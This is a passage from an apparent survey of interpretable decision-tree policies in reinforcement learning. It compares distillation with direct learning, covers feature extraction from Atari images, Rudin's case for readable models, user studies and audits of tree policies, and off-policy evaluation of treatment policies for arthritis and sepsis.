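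The identity behind VIPER follows from this definition. On average, A(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward at step t. When these terms are discounted and added up over an episode controlled by the tree, every value except the first cancels out. What remains is the tree's return minus V(s₀), the return that the expert would expect from the same start. Averaged over episodes, this gives

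J(tree) = J(expert) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, tree(sₜ)) ]

where the expectation covers the states that the tree visits. The loss depends only on the advantages, not on agreement with the expert.

VIPER uses the identity only to weight states, whereas Li and colleagues give every action its own cost, −A(s, a). Suppose that one leaf has to cover two states with these costs:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
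|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, where the expert takes A | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| State 2, where the expert takes C | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |

A learner that maximizes agreement with the expert picks A or C. So does VIPER, because both states have a weight of 10 and the expert never takes B. The advantage criterion picks B, which is only slightly worse than the best action in each state.

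A split is useful if it lets the two sides choose lower-cost actions. If splits were scored only by that reduction, every split that left both sides with the parent's action would score zero, and the choice among them would be arbitrary. Li and colleagues therefore score a split by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly they are spread over the actions. This score can show progress before the preferred action changes.

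The identity requires the states that the finished tree will visit, but the training data contain the states that the expert visited, so the method has to use the expert's states as an approximation. The two sets are similar only if the tree behaves much like the expert, and a small tree may not. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty α for each disagreement with the expert, which encourages the tree to behave more like it.

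The results on CartPole, averaged over ten runs, show why the penalty is needed. Here VIPER trains only on the expert's episodes, as the other methods do.

| Maximum tests | Agreement | VIPER's weights | Advantage | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 175.7 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 167.8 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| 15 | 176.9 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
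| 31 | 190.0 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| 63 | 190.8 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |

Using the advantage alone produced useless trees when they had three tests. With the penalty added, a tree with seven tests did better than agreement trees of every size in the table.

Li and colleagues report that their method had the highest return in 15 of 18 settings across CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, but that count takes the best of four versions of the method. The version in the last column of their results table beat plain agreement in 11 settings, tied in one and lost in six, even though the researchers had tried five values of α and kept the one with the highest return. The advantage criterion therefore helps on average, but not reliably.

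On Pong, they combined the criterion with VIPER's sampling and limited the trees to size 80. The new method matched standard VIPER's reward while training only on the expert's episodes, and its trees visited states more like the expert's. Without states from its student trees, VIPER scored −7.6, compared with a perfect 21. Better costs can thus partly replace the extra data that DAgger collects.

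The method also depends on good estimates of the advantage. For a PPO network, which has no Q-values, Li and colleagues use log π(a|s), much as VIPER does. This measures how strongly the network prefers an action, which may differ from how much return the action would lose. A later method, *RGMDT* (2024), also fits trees by minimizing the gap in return, and reports results close to those of deep networks on D4RL, a set of harder benchmark tasks.

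### Distillation without the usual imitation gap

The advantage criterion could remove the best-documented failure of imitation. In PotholeWorld, it assigns a score to lane 1, the cautious choice, even though the expert never drives there, so a leaf can choose that lane. Over the whole road, lane 1 loses about 5 points compared with the expert, while lane 3 loses at least 70, so a tree without tests would choose lane 1, as the best directly learned tree does. The choice of lane does not affect how far the car moves, so the tree visits the same states as the expert and the approximation is exact. Greedy splits could still make larger trees worse. Li and colleagues did not test a task of this kind.

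The criterion would help less on the 12-by-12 frozen lake, because a method that trains only on the expert's states would waste leaves there, as VIPER did.

None of these distillation studies includes a tree of the same size trained directly on reward, so their results cannot show how large the imitation gap is. The 3,875 points lost on HalfCheetah could come from the size limit, greedy fitting or copying the wrong behaviour. Even a tree that beats its expert may be worse than the best tree of its size, because the expert may be poor. Vos and Verwer's comparison at equal numbers of leaves comes closer to measuring the gap, and the better method in it varied by task.

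## Images and other high-dimensional inputs

Most of the trees discussed so far take a few meaningful numbers as input, such as a pole's angle or a robot's position. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen typically receives four consecutive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. Small trees perform poorly on such inputs, whether they are distilled or learned directly. Researchers therefore put a feature extractor in front of the tree to turn the image into a few numbers, which limit how readable and reliable the policy can be.

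### Why tests on single pixels fail

Suppose a ball appears as one bright pixel in a row of 84, with every position equally likely. If the tree receives the ball's position as a number, each test can halve the possibilities, so seven tests are enough to locate it. If the tree receives the 84 brightness values instead, each test can check only one pixel. That pixel is nearly always dark, so a test provides about 0.09 bits of information instead of 1, and locating the ball can take 83 tests. *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks* (Custode and Iacca, 2022) likewise argues that a single raw input may carry too little meaning to base a decision on.

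This affects distillation even though the expert can label every image. The ball's position hardly determines the right action without the paddle's position, so CART measures almost no improvement from any first split, much as in the XOR problem.

The number of possible tests is also an obstacle to direct learning. With three thresholds per pixel, an iterative bounding MDP would have 84,672 information-gathering actions. SYMPOL's full tree of depth 7 would need a score and a threshold for every pixel at each of its 127 tests, or about 7.2 million numbers. In evolutionary search, most random mutations would pick an irrelevant pixel.

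### How many splits a diagonal boundary needs

Even when the tree receives object positions, many decisions depend on how two of them compare. Suppose a ball and a paddle have horizontal positions b and p, each between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely. The agent should go left if the ball is left of the paddle (b < p) and right otherwise. If we plot b against p, the boundary between the two actions is the diagonal of the unit square, but each leaf of an axis-aligned tree covers a rectangle.

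Suppose the diagonal crosses a leaf over a width of ℓ. The leaf can name only one action, so it is wrong on an area of at least ℓ²/2. The widths for all leaves add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when the L leaves share the diagonal equally:

smallest error = L · (1/L)² / 2 = 1/(2L)

A staircase of rectangles achieves this minimum.

| Tests | Leaves | States with the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
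| 1 | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 10 | 5% |
| 49 | 50 | 1% |
| 499 | 500 | 0.1% |

An oblique tree makes no errors with the single test b − p < 0.

The axis-aligned tree is wrong more often if the agent plays well, because the paddle then stays close to the ball. If the paddle and ball are never more than a tenth of the screen apart, and all such states are equally likely, the best tree with 50 leaves is wrong in about 5 percent of states. But these errors may not reduce return much, since they occur when the paddle is almost in line with the ball.

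### Object positions and editable trees

INTERPRETER, the distillation method that can test the difference between two features, gives its trees the coordinates of objects in the game. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* gets these coordinates from OCAtari, a tool that reads the game's memory, so the system need not recognize objects in an image. The axis-aligned trees that fell far short of their experts on Atari also had these coordinates, so they failed because of the form of their tests, not because of pixel inputs.

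Difference tests are practical only when there are few features. The game Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. On games of this size, fitting the trees ran out of memory until the researchers removed features that never change. That left 54 features in Seaquest, or 1,431 pairs. Using the 28,224 raw pixel values instead would give about 398 million pairs.

INTERPRETER turns each tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. One program for Pong has six conditions and scores 15.5 out of 21, but one condition tests the opponent's vertical position. The opponent follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9 percent correlated, so a policy can learn to rely on the opponent's position instead of the ball's, and can then fail in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The researchers replaced the opponent's position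 with the ball's in that condition, and the edited program did as well as before in the original game and maintained that performance in the modified one.

Seaquest rewards killing enemies but not rescuing divers, and neither the network nor the tree brought the collected divers to the surface. The researchers added a line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when the first diver's horizontal position is above 0. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent without retraining.

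Named features make such edits possible, but a test that uses them can still be meaningless. Three tests in the Seaquest program mix horizontal and vertical positions. One of them subtracts a submarine's previous vertical position from the player's previous horizontal position.

In Tennis, no tree with up to 64 nodes matched its expert. The researchers then distilled two 32-node trees, one for each side of the net, and chose between them by comparing the players' vertical positions. Together they did better than a single 64-node tree. CART could have chosen the same comparison as its first test, so greedy splitting was probably part of why the single tree did worse, although fitting two trees may also have provided more training data.

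A list of objects can also omit something the task requires. In Seaquest, a tree cannot learn to surface when oxygen runs low if its features do not include the oxygen level. In MsPacman, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background and omit them from the list. These omissions limit both distilled and directly learned trees.

### Evolving the extractor together with the tree

Custode and Iacca evolve a feature extractor simple enough for a person to inspect. It has two filters, each covering 5 by 5 pixels in three colors. Each filter slides across the image and returns the coordinates of the place where it responds most strongly. A decision tree uses the resulting four numbers to choose the action.

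There is no expert, so the game score guides the evolution of both parts. One population contains 50 sets of filters and the other contains 50 trees. The algorithm tries every set of filters with every tree for three episodes, and each candidate's fitness is its best average score with any partner. Candidates that behave almost identically share one evaluation, which cut the number of evaluations by about 41 percent.

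The table shows average scores over five runs, with the best result from each run tested on 100 new episodes. With frame-skipping, the game repeats each action for a random number of frames.

| Game | Without frame-skipping | With frame-skipping | Best neural networks, with frame-skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −7.0 | 21 |
| Bowling | 220.2 | 189.7 | 260 |
| Boxing | 92.8 | 48.6 | 100 |

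The best Pong tree without frame-skipping gets a perfect score with three tests, but such a score can be misleading, because the tree never compares the ball's height with the paddle's. It moves the paddle down when the paddle is in the upper part of the screen and up when it is in the lower part, but leaves it still when the ball is near the bottom. One test compares the ball's height with the paddle's horizontal position, which never changes, so the test is just a fixed threshold on the ball's height. The tree probably wins because the game is predictable and these movements lead it into a favorable pattern.

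Random frame-skipping makes such a pattern hard to maintain, and the best run with it scored only 7.4. The filters also process one image at a time, so the tree gets no information about which way the ball is moving.

The best Boxing tree has a single test. It punches if the player is higher on the screen than the opponent and otherwise moves up. It scored 98 out of 100, although the filter for the player sometimes picked out part of the opponent instead. When that happens, the tree compares two parts of the opponent, and a person reading it would misunderstand why the agent punched.

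### Trees on features from a network's convolutional layers

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) takes the features from the expert itself. The expert is a convolutional network, whose layers of learned filters condense four image frames into 16 numbers. ReShap records these numbers and the expert's actions over 1,000 episodes, then fits a tree to them. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't add states that the tree visits. It also computes Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a decision, but uses them only to explain the result.

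The table shows each tree's return as a percentage of its expert's. In LunarLander, the tree receives eight physical features, such as speed and angle, instead of features from an image.

| Expert | MsPacman | RoadRunner | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | about 100% | 102.7% | 81.8% |
| DQN | about 100% | 98.9% | 45.6% |

A third expert, trained with A2C, took the same action in every recorded state of both Atari games, so copying it was trivial.

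The trees copied their experts better from images than from eight physical features, probably because the expert had learned its 16 image features in order to choose actions from them. The convolutional layers still compute those features, and the tree replaces only the final step of choosing an action. The reported returns come from unpruned trees, while the printed trees stop at depth 3, so the results do not show that a tree small enough to read would perform as well.

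Even a short tree explains little when its features have no known meaning. In one MsPacman state, the printed tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A language model's explanation of this decision mostly repeats that the features were above or below their thresholds. In LunarLander, by contrast, the tree fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a threshold, and a person can judge whether that rule makes sense.

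Someone watching MsPacman could not predict the agent's action from the tree alone, because only the network can supply the 16 numbers. The policy is therefore simulatable only in its last step. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning and suggest using vision-language models, which process both images and text, to find meaningful ones.

They also asked 50 people to work out the tree's action in four MsPacman states, but this study appears to have used an older tree. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. These match a tree that tests feature 12 against a threshold of 14,173 in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025). For that tree, the researchers had selected 36 points near the boundaries between actions instead of using all recorded states. With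 either tree, people only need to compare numbers with thresholds, which they can do without understanding what the agent is reacting to.

### Named features and the errors behind them

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a system, iTRACE, that gives the tree features with names:

1. A vision-language model looks at example images and lists the features that matter. In a skiing game, these include the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal speed.
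2. A segmentation program divides each image into regions, and a second vision-language model writes code that computes the features from them.
3. This code is about 20,000 times slower than a small convolutional network, so such a network learns to predict its output from 7,000 images.
4. PPO trains a tree directly on the predicted features. Each test uses one feature, and the leaves contain short weighted sums.

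The researchers tested iTRACE on the skiing game, a grid puzzle and a highway-driving task. On all three, the tree scored higher than a neural network with the same features and nearly as high as a convolutional network trained on the images. A tree can therefore compete with a network once it has suitable features. The researchers did not test how well people understood these trees.

Each feature value is a prediction, although the feature names don't show this. In the grid puzzle, three of the four yes/no features were correct in 97.2 to 97.9 percent of test images, and the fourth was always correct. If the errors were independent, at least one feature would be wrong in about 7 percent of images.

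These figures measure agreement with the generated code, not with the actual game state. When labeling example images from the skiing game, the vision-language model sometimes missed the skier or mistook decoration for part of the skier. The researchers report that the final code still worked well. But if the code had repeated such a mistake, the network would have learned it and still counted as accurate.

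An error in an extracted feature changes the tree's path only when it moves the feature across a threshold. Suppose a test checks whether an obstacle is at most 10 units away, and the extractor can be off by 1 unit. The error makes no difference at a true distance of 15, but at 10.5 it can send the state down the wrong branch, and a reader could not tell this from the printed tree. The leaves on that branch may contain actions meant for a very different situation.

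iTRACE trains its tree on the predicted features, so the tree can adapt to consistent errors in them. INTERPRETER trains its trees on coordinates from the game's memory, so if an engineer later connected them to a camera and an object detector, the trees would not have adapted to the detector's errors. A proof about such a tree would cover only its response to given coordinates, and extending the proof to images would also require a guarantee for the detector.

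### Separating the features from the training method

None of these studies compares a directly learned tree with a distilled one using the same features from images.

| System | Source of the features | How the tree learns | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPRETER | Game memory | Distillation | Axis-aligned and oblique trees |
| Evolved filters | Two filters learned with the tree | Evolution on the game's score | Games with and without frame-skipping |
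| ReShap | The expert's convolutional layers | Distillation | Trees, linear regression and logistic regression |
| iTRACE | A network that predicts named features | PPO on reward | Trees and neural networks |

The scores from these studies are weak evidence about whether distillation or direct learning is better. INTERPRETER's Pong program scored 15.5 in a version of the game that sometimes repeats actions at random, while the evolved policies averaged −7.0 with frame-skipping. But INTERPRETER had the objects' exact coordinates, whereas evolution also had to learn how to find them, and the two versions of the game add randomness in different ways.

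The benchmarks on low-dimensional tasks give direct learning and distillation the same features, but their results may not carry over to games with dozens of objects. The evidence that representation matters is stronger, because INTERPRETER compared axis-aligned and oblique trees using the same coordinates and distillation method. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers could give both methods the same object positions, the same tests on differences between positions, and the same limit on leaves.

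## Evidence on trust in high-stakes control

Someone who calls a tree policy trustworthy can mean four different things:

- Readability means that a person can work out from the tree what the policy will do.
- Exactness means that the tree people read is the policy that controls the agent.
- Proven behaviour means that a proof, and not only a series of test runs, establishes some property of the policy.
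- Stability means that training again with another random seed gives a similar policy.

A policy can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a deployed tree with a thousand splits is exact but too large to read, and a short, readable tree may still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can understand, instead of adding a second model to explain an opaque one. Her main reason is that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, since one that always agreed with the opaque model could replace it. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

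Even an explanation that agrees closely with a model may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race. The same mistake is possible in Pong, where the opponent's height closely tracks the ball's. A tree that tests the opponent's height could agree almost perfectly with a network that uses only the ball, and a reader would then wrongly fault the network for relying on the opponent.

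This argument counts against a tree that explains a network still in control, but not against a distilled tree that has replaced it, because the network no longer makes any decisions. Rudin herself accepts opaque models as intermediate tools, for instance to find out how well a model can perform, and a network that only labels training data has a similar role.

Some papers on tree policies do not distinguish between a tree that explains a network and a tree that replaces it. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, list VIPER among the methods that explain networks after the fact. Marton and colleagues write that information loss leaves people unsure whether they are interpreting the actual policy. Both objections hold as long as the network stays in control. Once the tree is in control, the information loss only reduces return,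 which an engineer can measure by running the tree. SYMPOL has a practical advantage because it leaves behind no stronger network that someone might prefer to deploy.

Rudin also criticizes greedy methods such as CART, which may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. She would rather search for the model that minimizes

share of errors + λ · size

where λ is the accuracy that the user would give up to make the model one unit smaller. With λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1 percent of the training cases. This criticism applies to most distilled trees, including VIPER's, but also to DTPO's. It supports exact search over both.

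### When a network may be worth its opacity

Rudin says that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has not met an application where a network outperforms every readable policy by enough to justify its opacity, though she concedes that one could exist. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent.

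These are all predictions from tables of meaningful features, where each case is independent of the others. Control can be harder for a tree. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the trees that Ringer and Tokic distilled were far too large to read, yet they still lost nearly half of their expert's return.

Rudin makes two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would work only if someone had searched hard for a good interpretable model. On Lunar Lander, for example, SYMPOL's tree scored far below a neural network, but Costa's evolutionary search found a 37-node tree that scored almost as high as that network.

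A large gap that survives such a search is not enough to justify using the network. The network's advantage must also be measurable before deployment, in a realistic simulator or in safe trials. The safety case must rest on tests of the network itself, such as Farooq and Iqbal's simulations, and not on a tree fitted to it. A walking robot in a fenced-off test area could meet all these conditions, but a treatment policy for hospital patients usually could not.

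### Studies of people reading policies

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. The researchers reduced each of the network's weights to one of two values and left out the activation functions so that people could calculate the network's output by hand.

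For each policy, the participants predicted the agent's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the rule list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

Silva and colleagues analyze the ratings and times but not the share of correct predictions. Their study therefore shows that small trees take less effort to follow than even a simplified network, but not that people predict the trees' outputs more accurately. It also covers only one easy task.

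The researchers learned the tree in this study directly, by training a soft tree on reward and then converting it. They also fitted ordinary trees to the recorded actions of their best model, but did not show these copies to the participants. On CartPole, the copies averaged only 66 out of 500 points, while the converted tree averaged 499.5. However, DAgger and VIPER do far better on this task than such plain copying.

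*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports a user study in which nineteen machine learning practitioners compared INTERPRETER's Pong program, a distilled tree, with policies from three other methods, which produce logical rules or equations. The practitioners judged how well they could see which features matter, how the policy uses them, and whether it picks the right action for the right reason. They rated INTERPRETER highest on all three. These ratings are opinions, and the practitioners did not have to predict any actions. The paper describes the study as limited and recommends including participants from outside machine learning.

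*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does ask participants for predictions. They observe two agents in a simulated search and rescue mission, read an explanation in ordinary language, and choose the agent's next move according to it. The researchers also distill the agents' behaviour into trees, but the participants read sentences, so the task does not measure how well people follow a tree. The 50 people in the study by Qian and colleagues did work through a tree, but its features had no known meaning.

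None of these studies showed people a directly learned tree and a distilled one for the same task. Readers cannot see how a tree was trained, so any difference would have to come from its size, its choice of features or its redundant tests. Researchers mostly estimate readability from node counts. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can handle about seven items at once. A tree with three tests is within that limit, but SYMPOL's average of 50 nodes is well above it. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, say that controlled user studies are still needed to find out which measures match human understanding. Bewley's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, also lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

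### What audits of trees have found

Reading a policy can reveal a fault even when the policy scores well. Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL to train a decision tree on DistShift, a grid puzzle in which the agent has to get past lava to a goal. The lava and the goal stay in the same places throughout training. The tree solved the puzzle every time, but the tests at its nodes showed that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava, not to look for the goal.

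The researchers then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Opaque policies failed in the same way. When the researchers retrained SYMPOL with random positions, the new tree detected the goal and solved the changed puzzles.

In this audit, reading the tree suggested what to test, and the test confirmed the fault. The audit is good evidence for readable policies but not for direct learning in particular, because an engineer could also have read the distilled trees, which scored slightly higher than SYMPOL on DistShift. The corrections to INTERPRETER's programs for Pong and Seaquest came from reading distilled trees.

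In all three cases, the researchers had a good idea of what to look for. DistShift exists to test for this kind of failure, and earlier work had already described the faults in Pong and Seaquest. The audits therefore do not show how often a reader would find a fault without that prior knowledge.

Larger trees allow only partial audits. Vos and Verwer explain their CartPole tree path by path, which is easy because it has only four. They say their tree for the swing-up task, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, may be too large to interpret exactly. Readers can still see that its first splits divide the track into three regions and that two of its subtrees roughly mirror each other, as one would expect in a symmetrical task.

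A distilled tree's size can show how an agent behaves. For two of the Atari agents that Qian and colleagues distilled, the tree was a single leaf because the agent always took the same action. Counting the actions would also have shown this.

A tree can also have a transparent structure and still behave unpredictably. In *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, Polenciuc (2025) fitted trees to recorded data from simulated robots. Each tree's inputs are the robot's state, the time, and the return-to-go, which is the reward the robot should still collect. The user sets this target at the start, and the program subtracts each reward the robot earns. The robot may therefore act differently in the same physical state, depending on the initial target and the rewards so far. To explain one action, an auditor would have to reconstruct that history.

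In one hopping-robot task, lowering the initial target from 0.90 to 0.85 reduced the score from 113.5 to 58.6 with one random seed. At 0.85, scores across five seeds ranged from 13.6 to 97.8. Polenciuc concludes that a simple structure alone does not make a policy transparent in practice.

That conclusion is plausible, but the tree in this test could have up to 30 levels and any number of leaves, so a person could not have read it. Trees limited to a depth of three or to eight leaves averaged only 8.0 points across nine tasks, against 76.8 for an ensemble of 1,000 trees. It is unclear whether a small tree that scored well would be as fragile. The problem would affect both distillation and direct learning, because it comes from an input that gives the policy a form of memory.

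### Proofs and repeated training

Proving a property of a tree policy requires a model of the environment and a tree small enough for the verification program to handle. The program works the same way however the tree was trained. The clearest examples involve distilled trees, such as the corrected tree of Bastani and colleagues, which provably never loses in toy Pong. Exact search instead proves that no tree of the same size has a higher return in the given model than the tree it finds. That tree may still cause accidents if the reward does not penalize them enough. The benchmarks for SYMPOL and DTPO consist of test episodes and include no proofs of safety.

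There is little evidence on stability. In the CartPole replication by Kohler and colleagues, imitation produced similar trees across seeds, while iterative bounding MDPs did not. This favors distillation, but only over one direct method on one task. Stable training also does not protect against learning the wrong goal, as both trees and networks did in DistShift.

### Treatment policies from patient records

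A learning agent cannot experiment on patients, so *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) uses records of past treatment. Neither approach works in its usual form with only these records, because DAgger has to put the student in control and most direct methods have to try out their trees. Matsson and colleagues instead fit trees to the decisions of many clinicians, who serve as the expert.

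They studied rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For arthritis, they used 1,565 patients from a US registry and grouped the drugs into eight treatment options. The reward is 10 minus a clinical index of disease activity at the next visit. For sepsis, they used 11,482 intensive care patients. Every four hours, for up to 24 hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward is 100 if the patient survives and −100 otherwise.

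A single tree for arthritis was needlessly complicated. Most patients stay on their current drug, so the tree first split by drug and then repeated many of the same tests in each branch. The researchers replaced it with one tree for the first treatment, one that predicts whether the patient will switch, and one that predicts the new treatment. Together, these trees predicted the clinicians' choices better than the single tree or a recurrent neural network that used the full history. They scored 94.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 92.0 for the single tree and 91.8 for the network. For sepsis, the network was slightly ahead, with 88.1 against 86.8. The readable models lost little accuracy on either data set, as Rudin would expect for structured data.

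The trees also match known practice. For example, they show that patients on an older type of drug, or on none, are more likely to switch when their disease is more active.

The proposed policy always gives the treatment that clinicians chose most often for patients in the same leaf. To estimate how well it would do, Matsson and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives each patient's record the weight

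w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the proposed policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment, and μ is the estimated probability that clinicians choose it. Suppose the proposed policy always chooses the most common treatment, and clinicians choose that treatment half the time at each of six decisions. About one record in 64 then follows the policy throughout and has a weight of 2⁶ = 64, while every other record has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

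The table shows the average estimates over 50 random splits of the data. Higher values are better.

| Policy | Arthritis value | Effective sample | Sepsis value | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' recorded decisions | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
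| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

For arthritis, the most common treatment would lower the average disease index from about 11.1 to 9.3, crossing the threshold of 10 between moderate and low activity. For sepsis, the estimated gain is small and uncertain. It corresponds to a rise in survival from about 86 to 87 percent, and the middle half of the estimates runs from 66.8 to 82.9.

The last row shows why the effective sample size matters. Its estimate that 99 percent of sepsis patients would survive if doctors chose their treatment at random is based on the equivalent of two patients, as is the impressive estimate for the deep Q-network. Matsson and colleagues tried four reinforcement learning methods, two of which are designed for learning from fixed records. None had an effective sample size above 8 for arthritis or 20 for sepsis.

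If an engineer distilled the Q-network into a tree, or trained a tree directly on the same rewards, doctors could read the policy, but the records would still provide almost no evidence of how patients would fare under it. The third row shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Choosing by outcome instead of frequency is a step towards optimizing the reward, and it cuts the effective sample size for arthritis from 406 to 17. When only records are available, the case for imitation is that people can check the result, even if a better policy exists.

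Importance sampling can be biased even when the effective sample is large, because it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors depart from the usual treatment mainly for patients who look especially ill, and the records do not show how ill those patients looked, the usual treatment will appear better than it is. Matsson points out that no statistical test can verify this assumption, but that an interpretable model helps people judge it. A doctor who reads the tree may notice that it never tests something doctors consider at the bedside.
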